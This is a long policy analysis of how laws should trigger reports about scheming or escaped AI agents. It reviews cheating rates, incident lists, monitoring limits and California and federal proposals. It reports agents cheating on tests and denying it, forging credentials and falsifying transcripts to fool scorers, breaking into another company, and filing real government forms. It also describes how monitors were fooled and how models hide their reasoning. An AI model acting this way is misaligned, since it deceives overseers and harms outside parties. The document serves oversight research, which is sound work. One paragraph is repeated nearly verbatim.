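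The other common kind of result is a series of tests in which nothing bad happens. Højmark and colleagues used about 300 runs for each of their figures on broken promises, so 300 is a realistic number. If a model does something with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing it zero times in 300 independent runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01$$

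If 300 test runs show no scheming, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a model that a company ran 100,000 times a day would scheme 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs with no scheming.

Even this assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If it recognised 270 of the 300 runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 30 runs would be informative, and the limit would rise to nearly 10 per cent. If it recognised all of them, there would be no limit. More runs of the same kind wouldn't help, and the developer can't easily tell how many runs to discard, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

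### Cheating in tests that do not invite it

Tests of ordinary skills avoid some of the problems with elaborate scenarios, because nobody has designed them to tempt the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five models the institute tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks did cheat, and that most would not admit it when asked. The denials are more relevant to scheming than the cheating is, because they add concealment.

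Cheating also affects rules based on capabilities. AISI points out that a model that exploits a flaw in a test may appear to have an ability it lacks. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, may appear to lack an ability it has. A developer that uses a capability threshold to avoid arguing about a model's honesty therefore still has to ask whether the model cheated or sandbagged on the test.

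In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable cheating rates. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rest of the ranking, including 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

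Differences this large are probably real, and they suggest that developers have a good deal of control over how often their models cheat. A cheating rate could also be useful in a contract, where a customer could insist on the right to stop using any model that cheats in more than, say, 5 per cent of runs. But the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the test can't establish whether the model is above or below that limit. The contract would have to specify whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the top of the range, because that could determine whether the customer has the right to stop using the model.

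A cheating rate can also include behaviour that isn't deceptive. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This was harmful, but the agent may have been careless rather than covert. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the scores harder to inflate, but a model could still recognise the general style of a test. The company also sells private evaluations to developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

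### Incidents among agents doing real work

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the most thorough outside study of agents working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited chains of thought, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

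METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents so far in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR left out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, which makes the list more relevant to a law like California's than most published research.

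METR picked the 44 incidents because they were interesting or well described, so 25 out of 44 does not show a rate of 57 per cent. It took 18 from its own evaluations, where it had judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, and 24 from public documents. Companies supplied only 2, anonymously. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. A law or contract that counted incidents would penalise the companies that look hardest and disclose most.

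The severity scores also need some caution, because METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank incidents within each level of severity, and 7 of the incidents came from Anthropic's report on that same model. Companies could withdraw from the study without anyone being told, and could redact private information. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. All of this limits what anyone can infer from the absence of worse incidents, though it doesn't undermine the individual incidents reported.

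Reports from ordinary users are numerous, but almost none are checked. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* had collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model rated 121 of them as severe and 1,468 as negligible, and the site describes them as reports, not verified events. Many similar complaints about one model might be a good reason for a regulator to ask the developer for its logs, but they couldn't establish that the model deceived anyone.

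A single well-documented incident can be a stronger reason to trigger a report than any of these totals. If an agent's log shows that it altered a test result and then told its user that the test had passed, nobody needs to know how common this is before reporting it. The log records both the altered result and the false statement, and no researcher staged the situation. A halt is harder to justify on one incident, because the developer can reasonably ask whether it will happen again.

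### How far monitoring can be trusted

Real incidents become evidence only if somebody notices them. When METR compiled its list of incidents, none of the agents involved had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it. Within months, however, OpenAI's agents were writing false entries into their own transcripts.

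METR also tested monitoring directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which METR said would have exposed the plan almost immediately. A model has to do most of its planning in its chain of thought, and METR found that the most capable models of early 2026 couldn't manage long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. It therefore judged that disabling the monitors would be very hard for those models.

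That protection may not last, since GPT-6 Astra already reveals less in its chain of thought than an earlier model did. The written reasoning was already incomplete. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer, and the models often used it without mentioning it. They also cite work suggesting that models trained under a monitor that penalises cheating can learn to omit their intentions from their written reasoning. A developer that trains a model to satisfy its monitor may therefore destroy evidence that a trigger relies on.

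Large-scale monitoring can also produce far more false alarms than real detections when incidents are rare. Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those transcripts would have produced about 4.8 million false alarms. Developers therefore need other models, and then people, to check a flag before it can justify even a report.

### Looking inside the model

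A model's internal activity might be a better guide than its words and actions, which can mislead. Developers can train a probe, a simple program that looks for a particular pattern in the numbers a model computes. Højmark and colleagues summarise two results from Anthropic. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, such a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even though the instructions didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were not, and this distinction grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

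The last result is the strongest because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. A probe alone may pick up a pattern that accompanies the behaviour without causing it.

A model can be aware of a grader without deceiving it, just as a student can think about the examiner throughout an exam and still answer every question honestly. The 5 per cent figure also depends on the monitor's error rates. If the monitor catches 80 per cent of real cases and falsely flags 1 per cent of the rest, about a fifth of its flags are mistakes. If it falsely flags 5 per cent of the rest, it would produce the same 5 per cent figure for a model that never thought about graders.

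Outsiders would also find this evidence hard to check, because they would need access to the model's weights as well as its transcripts, and an agreed method for deciding what a pattern means. Even Anthropic got only weak evidence about Claude Mythos 5 this way. If a law required a halt when a pattern was interpreted as scheming, developers would have a reason not to look for such patterns, or to train the model until the pattern disappeared, even though the behaviour might remain.

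Internal evidence is more useful once an incident has raised a specific question. Suppose an agent enters a false result in a log and claims it made a mistake. If probes with known error rates indicate that it represented the correct result at the time, and changing that representation changes what it writes, an honest mistake becomes much less likely. An investigator could reasonably use this evidence to decide whether the model should stay in service, but the false entry alone would have been reason enough to report the incident.

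## Proposals to rewrite the reporting trigger

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI model breaks out of its limits. Since June 2026, California officials, members of Congress and outside lawyers have proposed several ways to change that. Most of the detailed proposals would require some reports even if nobody was hurt. They differ on how much a developer must conclude about a model's deceptiveness or danger before having to report anything. By early December, none of the proposals to widen the reporting duty had become law.

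### California's order and the November report

Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, about five weeks after a state official told legislators that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold. The order directs California's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, the changes should include a new definition of critical safety incident that covers loss-of-control incidents like the July break-in. The governor in effect conceded that the law should have covered the break-in.

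*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the order's other subjects, which include mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, and kill switches. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that Newsom was reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut those models down promptly.

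The agency's report came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The report also recommends wider incident reporting, "verified risk-containment protocols" that would let a company shut down its models, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

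The requirement for verified protocols addresses the risk that untested safeguards will fail. In July OpenAI replaced the internal service that its agents had taken over, but agents were posting messages on the replacement a day after testing resumed. A shutdown procedure that nobody has tested against a persistent model may also fail.

However, the governor's announcement does not give new wording for the incident definition or specify what would count as an emergency. Legislators could expand reporting by deleting California's condition about catastrophic risk, by adding new kinds of incident alongside the clause on deceptive models, or by replacing that clause. These options would have quite different effects on a company that catches a model lying to its monitors.

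Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, which would mean January 2028 for a bill passed in 2027. An urgency clause would let the bill take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds vote.

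Newsom has signed two related bills, and the order directed agencies to implement them faster. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state approves independent organisations to assess AI models for safety. The criteria for approving these organisations are due by 1 May 2027. If someone sues a developer over harm, an assessment is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability, which gives companies some reason to get one. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, starting in 2029. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor or changes which incidents it must report.

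OpenAI also wants a stronger law. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company called in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law. Bastians and Herbosch add that OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting. This support could make amendments easier to pass, but it commits OpenAI to very little until an amendment is drafted. A company can sincerely favor better safeguards and still object to a rule requiring it to report every failure of its existing ones.

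### The Institute for Law & AI's draft amendments

The most detailed proposal for California comes from the Institute for Law & AI, which published its recommendations in response to the executive order. It thinks a developer can't judge with confidence whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It would therefore base the duty mainly on observable events. A developer would have to report each of these when it occurs, whether or not any harm results:

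- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or altering or stealing them
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure

A developer would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that its model materially contributed to, if the harm falls within one of the law's categories of catastrophic risk or comes from automated AI research. The harm would not have to reach 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

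Under this draft, the July attack would clearly be reportable. The duty could have started much earlier, when OpenAI noticed its agents' forbidden internet access around 26 May, because the agents had circumvented its controls. If California's present 15-day deadline had applied, a report would have been due in about the second week of June, a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. The state might not have done anything useful with the report, but it could have asked why OpenAI was continuing the tests.

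The draft is less clear about a model that deceives its developer without escaping containment. California's existing clause covers the subversion of "controls or monitoring", while the institute's new category mentions only controls. If an agent falsified its activity log, it would subvert monitoring, but a developer could argue that every control was still in place. Adding "or monitoring" to the category would prevent that argument.

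The rewritten trigger may also produce a lot of reports. Agents get round small restrictions fairly often, and a coding agent that ignores an instruction not to edit a particular file has arguably circumvented a control. The Office of Emergency Services has already objected to making every security problem at an AI company reportable. Removing the condition about catastrophic risk makes the rule much easier to apply but also removes the only filter for severity. The institute's draft would let the office add categories by regulation, and the legislature might want to let the office exclude trivial cases as well.

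The institute would also make the reporting duty depend on the developer instead of the model. SB 53 covers an incident only if the model involved passed the law's computing threshold, and public information doesn't show whether the internal research model behind most of the July attack did. If it did not, much of the argument about deception was irrelevant, because a report would have depended on what the smaller number of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had done. Under the draft, a company that has trained one frontier model would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training. This would matter more over time, since developers are learning to get the same abilities with less computing.

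A further duty covers near misses and any other incident that, in the developer's own opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. The institute argues that this breadth creates no legal uncertainty because the duty depends on what the developer believes. That is true for an honest company, but a company could avoid reporting by never concluding that an incident was material. Proving that it had reached that conclusion would probably require an internal message in which someone called the incident serious.

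One of Anthropic's October disclosures shows where such a catch-all might help. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic told the government about the incident, even though it fits none of the institute's specific categories well, since the model had not broken into anything or obviously deceived anyone.

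### Investigating after the report

A wider trigger would produce more incident reports but would not necessarily improve understanding of the incidents. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. This gap is particularly serious for deception, because a short account written in the first few days will usually describe what a model did, while the evidence of what it was trying to hide may be in millions of words of transcripts.

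The European rules only partly solve this. They require a final report on causes, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that they don't require an independent investigation. GovAI also observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and the AI firms themselves. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited. Wijk and colleagues, for example, had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how it handled the incident.

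The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems involved with help from outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. With these powers, the state could have asked OpenAI whether its graders and monitors received the falsified transcripts or some other record, which the two published accounts leave unclear.

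A duty to keep evidence "of an incident" does not protect records that a company deletes before it realises there was one. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, and the company found it in August only because it still had the transcripts. The institute's separate proposal to require companies to maintain reasonable detection procedures would help, and so would a minimum period for keeping all agents' logs. Keeping every log for five years could be expensive and would create privacy problems when customers' data is involved, so the minimum period would probably have to be shorter.

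The institute also wants to replace the summaries that large developers now send the state about internal use. Developers would report every quarter on each category of catastrophic risk, and within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level they had last reported. These reports could include evidence of scheming from staged tests, which California's incident rule excludes. Under the proposal, the state could also send confidential alerts to other developers exposed to the same weakness. At present a company can tell the state that its agents found a way out of a common type of sandbox, but the law doesn't authorise the state to warn the company's competitors.

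Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, take a more gradual view. They defend SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own risk management while the government checks their claims. They consider the law a first step and think California will need to ensure that it receives sufficient information on serious incidents. They also treat the sorting of incoming reports as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. That is a fair warning about the institute's broader categories, because reports that nobody has time to read would do little good. (Several contributors have since changed jobs, including one who went to the Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.)

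### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The printed draft is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill keeps California's four kinds of critical safety incident, any one of which would require a report.

Three of the four would no longer require harm. The federal bill drops California's requirement that a loss of control or a theft of weights injure someone, but it keeps the clause on deception almost word for word, including the condition that the model's conduct "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that caught a model lying to its monitors would still have to judge whether the conduct met that condition, which is as difficult under the bill as under California's law.

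Loss of control would therefore be the best basis for reporting an incident like the one in July, but the bill's definitions don't explain the phrase. On a broad reading, a developer has lost control of any model that escapes its test environment. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk gives this reading some support, because it refers to a model "evading control" of its developer or user. On a narrower reading, a developer loses control only when people can no longer direct the model or shut it down. OpenAI could argue that it hadn't lost control in this sense, because it never tried and failed to stop its agents. But it would then have to explain how it was directing hundreds of agents that were attacking another company without its knowledge. The broad reading therefore seems better, though Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence to the bill.

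A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form "a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. If OpenAI's discovery in early July of the intrusion into its own package service met that standard, the deadline would have passed before the agents reached Hugging Face. The developer would have to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Commerce Department could require more information by regulation. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

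The bill also contains an action threshold. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. An incident report would not automatically trigger an order, because someone would still have to connect a deceptive model to the prospect of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

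If it passed, the bill would probably prevent California from adopting the Institute for Law & AI's amendments. It would bar states from imposing new substantive incident-reporting obligations on developers, and Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, but they would enforce Congress's definition. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it, whereas the institute wants to cover smaller models.

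LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the other bills from this Congress, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Two other bills, and an objection

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, had introduced a broader reporting bill in June, before OpenAI's disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would cover behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to escape human oversight, "deceive evaluators or operators", get round safeguards, avoid shutdown or gain unauthorised access. An attempt would be enough to require a report, and the developer would not have to show any increase in catastrophic risk. The reference to evaluators closely fits agents that forged transcripts to fool a scorer.

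Its exemption for tests is narrower than California's. It applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour and was the sole cause of it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. A developer that found scheming in a staged test would therefore have to be fairly confident that the result was an artefact of the test before withholding it. That confidence would often be hard to justify, because staged tests are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in use. Under California's approach, uncertainty about the risk is instead a reason not to report.

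The bill defines near misses more carefully than the institute does. A near miss is an event in which serious harm was reasonably likely but was averted by something other than the developer's own safeguards, such as a third party's intervention or luck. An attack that the developer's monitor stopped would not count. Hugging Face's staff locked OpenAI's agents out, so this provision would also apply if the attack would otherwise have posed a serious risk to public safety.

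Developers would have to report within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that the activity had occurred, and add information as they learned it. The Secretary of Commerce could issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. In return, governments generally could not use a report to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. This protection makes it less risky for a company to report an ambiguous case. It could also make it harder for a state to hold a company to its published safety framework, unless the state found the evidence independently.

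The bill's main weakness is its breadth. On some coding and agent tests, models cheat in several per cent of runs or more, and much of that could count as trying to circumvent a safeguard. The bill tells the Secretary to avoid undue burdens, which might lead to a filter on what must be reported. The Secretary would also have to set rules for which models are covered, giving particular weight to their capabilities and risks, and companies would have nothing to report until those rules existed. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no progress since the House referred the bill to committee on 25 June.

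Moran also joined Ted Lieu, a Democrat, on the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss-of-control event, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and keep the records investigators need, according to CFO Dive. The damage threshold is a tenth of California's, but the July incident would still have fallen well short of it, so whether this bill covered the incident would also depend on the meaning of "loss of control."

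Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, disputes that the recent incidents involved models outsmarting their developers. He blames faulty test environments, which companies could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards. This explains Anthropic's incidents well, since a configuration mistake had left internet access open, but it explains less about OpenAI's agents, which forged a credential and falsified transcripts. Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting system, and his diagnosis is a good reason to base it on what happened. A developer could then report an escape without first deciding whether the model or the sandbox was to blame.

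### The White House accord

The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not make any incident legally reportable. But Hoefer reports that in October, after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

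The July attack would plainly be an incident in this sense, but many minor failures would be too, since "incidents involving their models" could mean almost anything. The day after Michael's appointment, NIST and two federal security agencies published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training, but these are also voluntary. A company that didn't report an incident might anger the White House, but it would not break a reporting law.

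### Which proposals would have covered July

The July incident is a fairly easy test for a new rule, because agents broke into a real company. A harder test is the earlier example of an agent that alters its own logs without escaping or hurting anyone. Of the detailed texts, only Moran's reporting bill clearly covers both, assuming the Secretary had designated the model.

| Proposal | Was the July incident reportable? | Deciding words | Would it cover an agent that only alters its logs? |
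|---|---|---|---|
| California agency's November report | Probably, if the new definition follows the governor's order | No definition in the announcement | Unclear |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | None, as they concern verifiers and auditors | No |
| Institute for Law & AI draft | Yes | "an autonomous cyberattack by a model" | Only if monitoring counts as a control, or the developer considers it material |
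| FRONTIER Act | Probably | "Loss of control of such model" | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, for designated models | "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges" | Yes, for designated models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably, if an escape counts as loss of control | "loss-of-control event", in TechRepublic's summary | Unlikely |
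| White House task force's demand | Yes, but without legal force | Incidents involving developers' models, as Hoefer reports | Probably, but without legal force |

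## What a usable trigger must specify

Most proposals since June concern which events a developer should report. A drafter also has to decide where the event must happen, which models count, who judges the evidence and what consequences follow. Existing instruments differ on all these points. The table compares the provisions that come closest to covering scheming.

| | State laws | EU Act and code | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
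|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Serious harm or serious cybersecurity breach | Model reaches High or Critical capability | Model may be stealthy and aware enough to undermine human control | None needed for a risk report; separate threshold if AI doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Setting | Anywhere except a test designed to elicit the deception | Whole life cycle under the code, though the Act may exclude research before release | Deployment, some internal use, and development at Critical | Outside release and high-risk internal use | Real use, tests and audits |
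| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations | OpenAI's most capable models | Google's most capable models | Deployed Claude models |
| Severity | Materially higher risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Death, serious harm or a serious breach | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Significant harm | Catastrophic risk, as the company argues it |
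| Who judges | Developer | Developer, with review by the AI Office | Company leadership, advised by an internal panel | Company | Company, with some outside review |
| Deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 2 to 15 days | Before deployment, or during development at Critical | Before first outside release, then periodically | Regular reports, with updates between them |
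| Consequence | Report to the state | Report to the AI Office; separate duty to restrict a model whose risk is unacceptable | Safeguards, and a halt at Critical until adequate controls exist on paper | Safeguards if the company finds the risk unacceptable | Published argument, with no duty to halt |

In every column the developer is the first to judge its own model, and often the only one to do so for months. None of the instruments requires a halt simply because a model has deceived its developer. The companies' voluntary policies did little to fill gaps in the reporting laws. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had pledged to tell governments about certain dangerous capabilities, which is different from reporting what a model has done.

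The instruments differ most in how much certainty they require. Google DeepMind's level applies when the company can't rule out the danger, whereas California's clause applies only if the deception demonstrates it. New York's final text is in between. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) contrasts this with California's law, which requires a report only once an incident has definitely taken place. Sources disagree on when the Illinois duties start, with Latham & Watkins giving 1 January 2027 and Davis Wright Tremaine a date one year later.

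### Acts or intentions

A rule about outward acts doesn't require the developer to prove what a model intended, but it also covers accidents, such as a monitor that stops because a disk is full. The simplest fix is to count the event unless the developer can show that an ordinary fault caused it. A full disk leaves evidence, so an honest developer could clear most accidents within hours. A regulator should probably hear about the cases nobody can explain.

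The simplest repair is to shift the burden of proof to the developer, so that the event counts unless the developer can show that an ordinary fault caused it. Faults such as a full disk leave evidence, so an honest developer could clear most accidents within hours. A regulator should probably hear about the cases nobody can explain.

Companies in other industries have used vague reporting rules to dispute what they had to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and healthcare. When the federal road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that there were defects or that the problems concerned safety. One carmaker later recalled cars for the same faults that had been in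 dispute.

Their other example concerns data breaches. Some states didn't require companies to notify anyone about stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. The exemption depended on whether the data was encrypted, which usually meant it was safe, rather than on whether it was actually safe. An exemption for anything a model does during a test would have the same flaw.

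A trigger that lists events will mostly miss chronic failures. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* distinguishes these from acute failures, where a single action is clearly an attempt to cause something unacceptable. A model that keeps writing slightly insecure software is a chronic case, because no single program proves much. Periodic risk assessments are better suited to chronic failures, since someone has to study many outputs together to see the pattern.

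### Deception of whom

California's clause covers only deception of the developer. It should also cover deception of customers, who rely on logs to supervise the agents they use. The developer often can't see a customer's logs, so its duty should start only when it learns of the deception.

Attempts to deceive automated monitors and scorers should count as well, whether or not the checker exists. OpenAI's agents forged transcripts for an imaginary scorer, and those transcripts were just as informative about what the agents would do to a real one.

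Deception of users is hard to cover in a trigger because any chatbot that gives someone a false answer has deceived a user in the loose sense, and developers could never report every instance. A more workable trigger would cover only falsehoods about something that people use to oversee the model, such as its activity log or a test of its work. It would exclude a wrong answer about train times but probably include a coding agent's false report that its tests passed. Such false reports are common enough to need lighter treatment.

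### Tests

California's exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception is a sensible compromise between discouraging such tests and exempting everything that happens in any test. Its weakness is that the developer can see a test's result before deciding what the test was designed to elicit.

A drafter could fix this by requiring the developer to write down the test's purpose before running it. This takes a line or two, and medical researchers already register the purpose of clinical trials in advance for a similar reason. Whatever the test's purpose, the exemption should also end when the effects leave the test environment, because people outside it, such as the owner of a hacked server, did not agree to take part.

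Results from exempt tests still belong in the periodic summaries of risk that large developers send the state. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company gains by doing a poor one or none at all.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

In California's clause deception is necessary for a report but not sufficient, because the other conditions must hold too. Arnold and Llerena would make it sufficient but not necessary. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks each of four conditions is 80 per cent likely to hold, and that they are independent. The chance that all four hold is

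$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

When a trigger requires several conditions to be met together, a lawyer can believe that an incident probably meets each one and still honestly advise that it probably isn't reportable. Real conditions are rarely independent, so the effect will usually be weaker than if they were, but each added condition makes it less likely that an incident qualifies. Adding alternatives, any one of which is enough, makes it more likely.

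Confirmed deception should lead to a restriction when the model has, or could easily get, the ability and access to cause serious harm. Deception alone should not be enough to trigger action, because a weak model that lies clumsily to its monitor may not be able to do much damage. It should not be a requirement either, because a very stealthy model may need safeguards before it has done anything wrong, which is the idea behind Google DeepMind's level.

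### How much proof, and who decides

Acting on a suspicion is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the suspicion is right, $c$ the cost of acting needlessly and $m$ the cost of failing to act on a real case. Acting makes sense if $pm > (1-p)c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

If a needless notice wastes one day of staff time and a missing one does as much harm as wasting twenty, a notice is worth sending when the probability of scheming is above about 5 per cent. If a needless halt costs $100 million and failing to halt costs $150 million, the halt needs a probability of at least 40 per cent. With these invented figures, a flag that is right 29 per cent of the time should lead to a notice but not to a halt. The formula also explains why people who agree about the evidence can disagree sharply about halting. Someone who thinks an unchecked schemer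 could cost trillions of dollars will want to halt on almost any evidence.

This is an argument for a two-stage trigger, in which reasonable suspicion requires notice and confirmation requires action. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already applies a similar standard to employees. It lets an employee who works on these risks go to the Attorney General with "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must report only once it discovers an incident. An employee can therefore lawfully report a concern that the company, which has far more information, doesn't yet have to report.

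Having two stages also suits both sides of an older argument about evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from gathering it. They point out that Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, so other researchers couldn't learn from the incident. They criticize an article by Bommasani and colleagues, which holds that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". A short confidential notice commits nobody to much, so supporters of that article could accept weaker evidence for a notice and still require strong evidence for a halt.

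The notice can be short. Wei and Heim suggest that phased reports may suit severe AI incidents, with a first report soon after discovery and the details later. Arnold and Llerena would allow a bare notice wherever fuller reporting would interfere with containing the problem. Between notice and confirmation, the developer should have to keep the relevant records and stop running the model in the configuration that caused the problem. Both steps are easy to reverse if the suspicion is wrong.

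The developer has to decide whether to send a notice, because nobody else has seen the evidence. It shouldn't also decide whether the event is confirmed, because by then it may have a product at stake. In California, nobody else clearly has the power to confirm it. The Office of Emergency Services faces limits, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

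### Too many reports

The main objection to a low bar is that it would flood the agency with reports. Wei and Heim take this seriously, citing a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, ten harmful events a year would come with 3,000 near misses, and California's office must review every report a developer sends.

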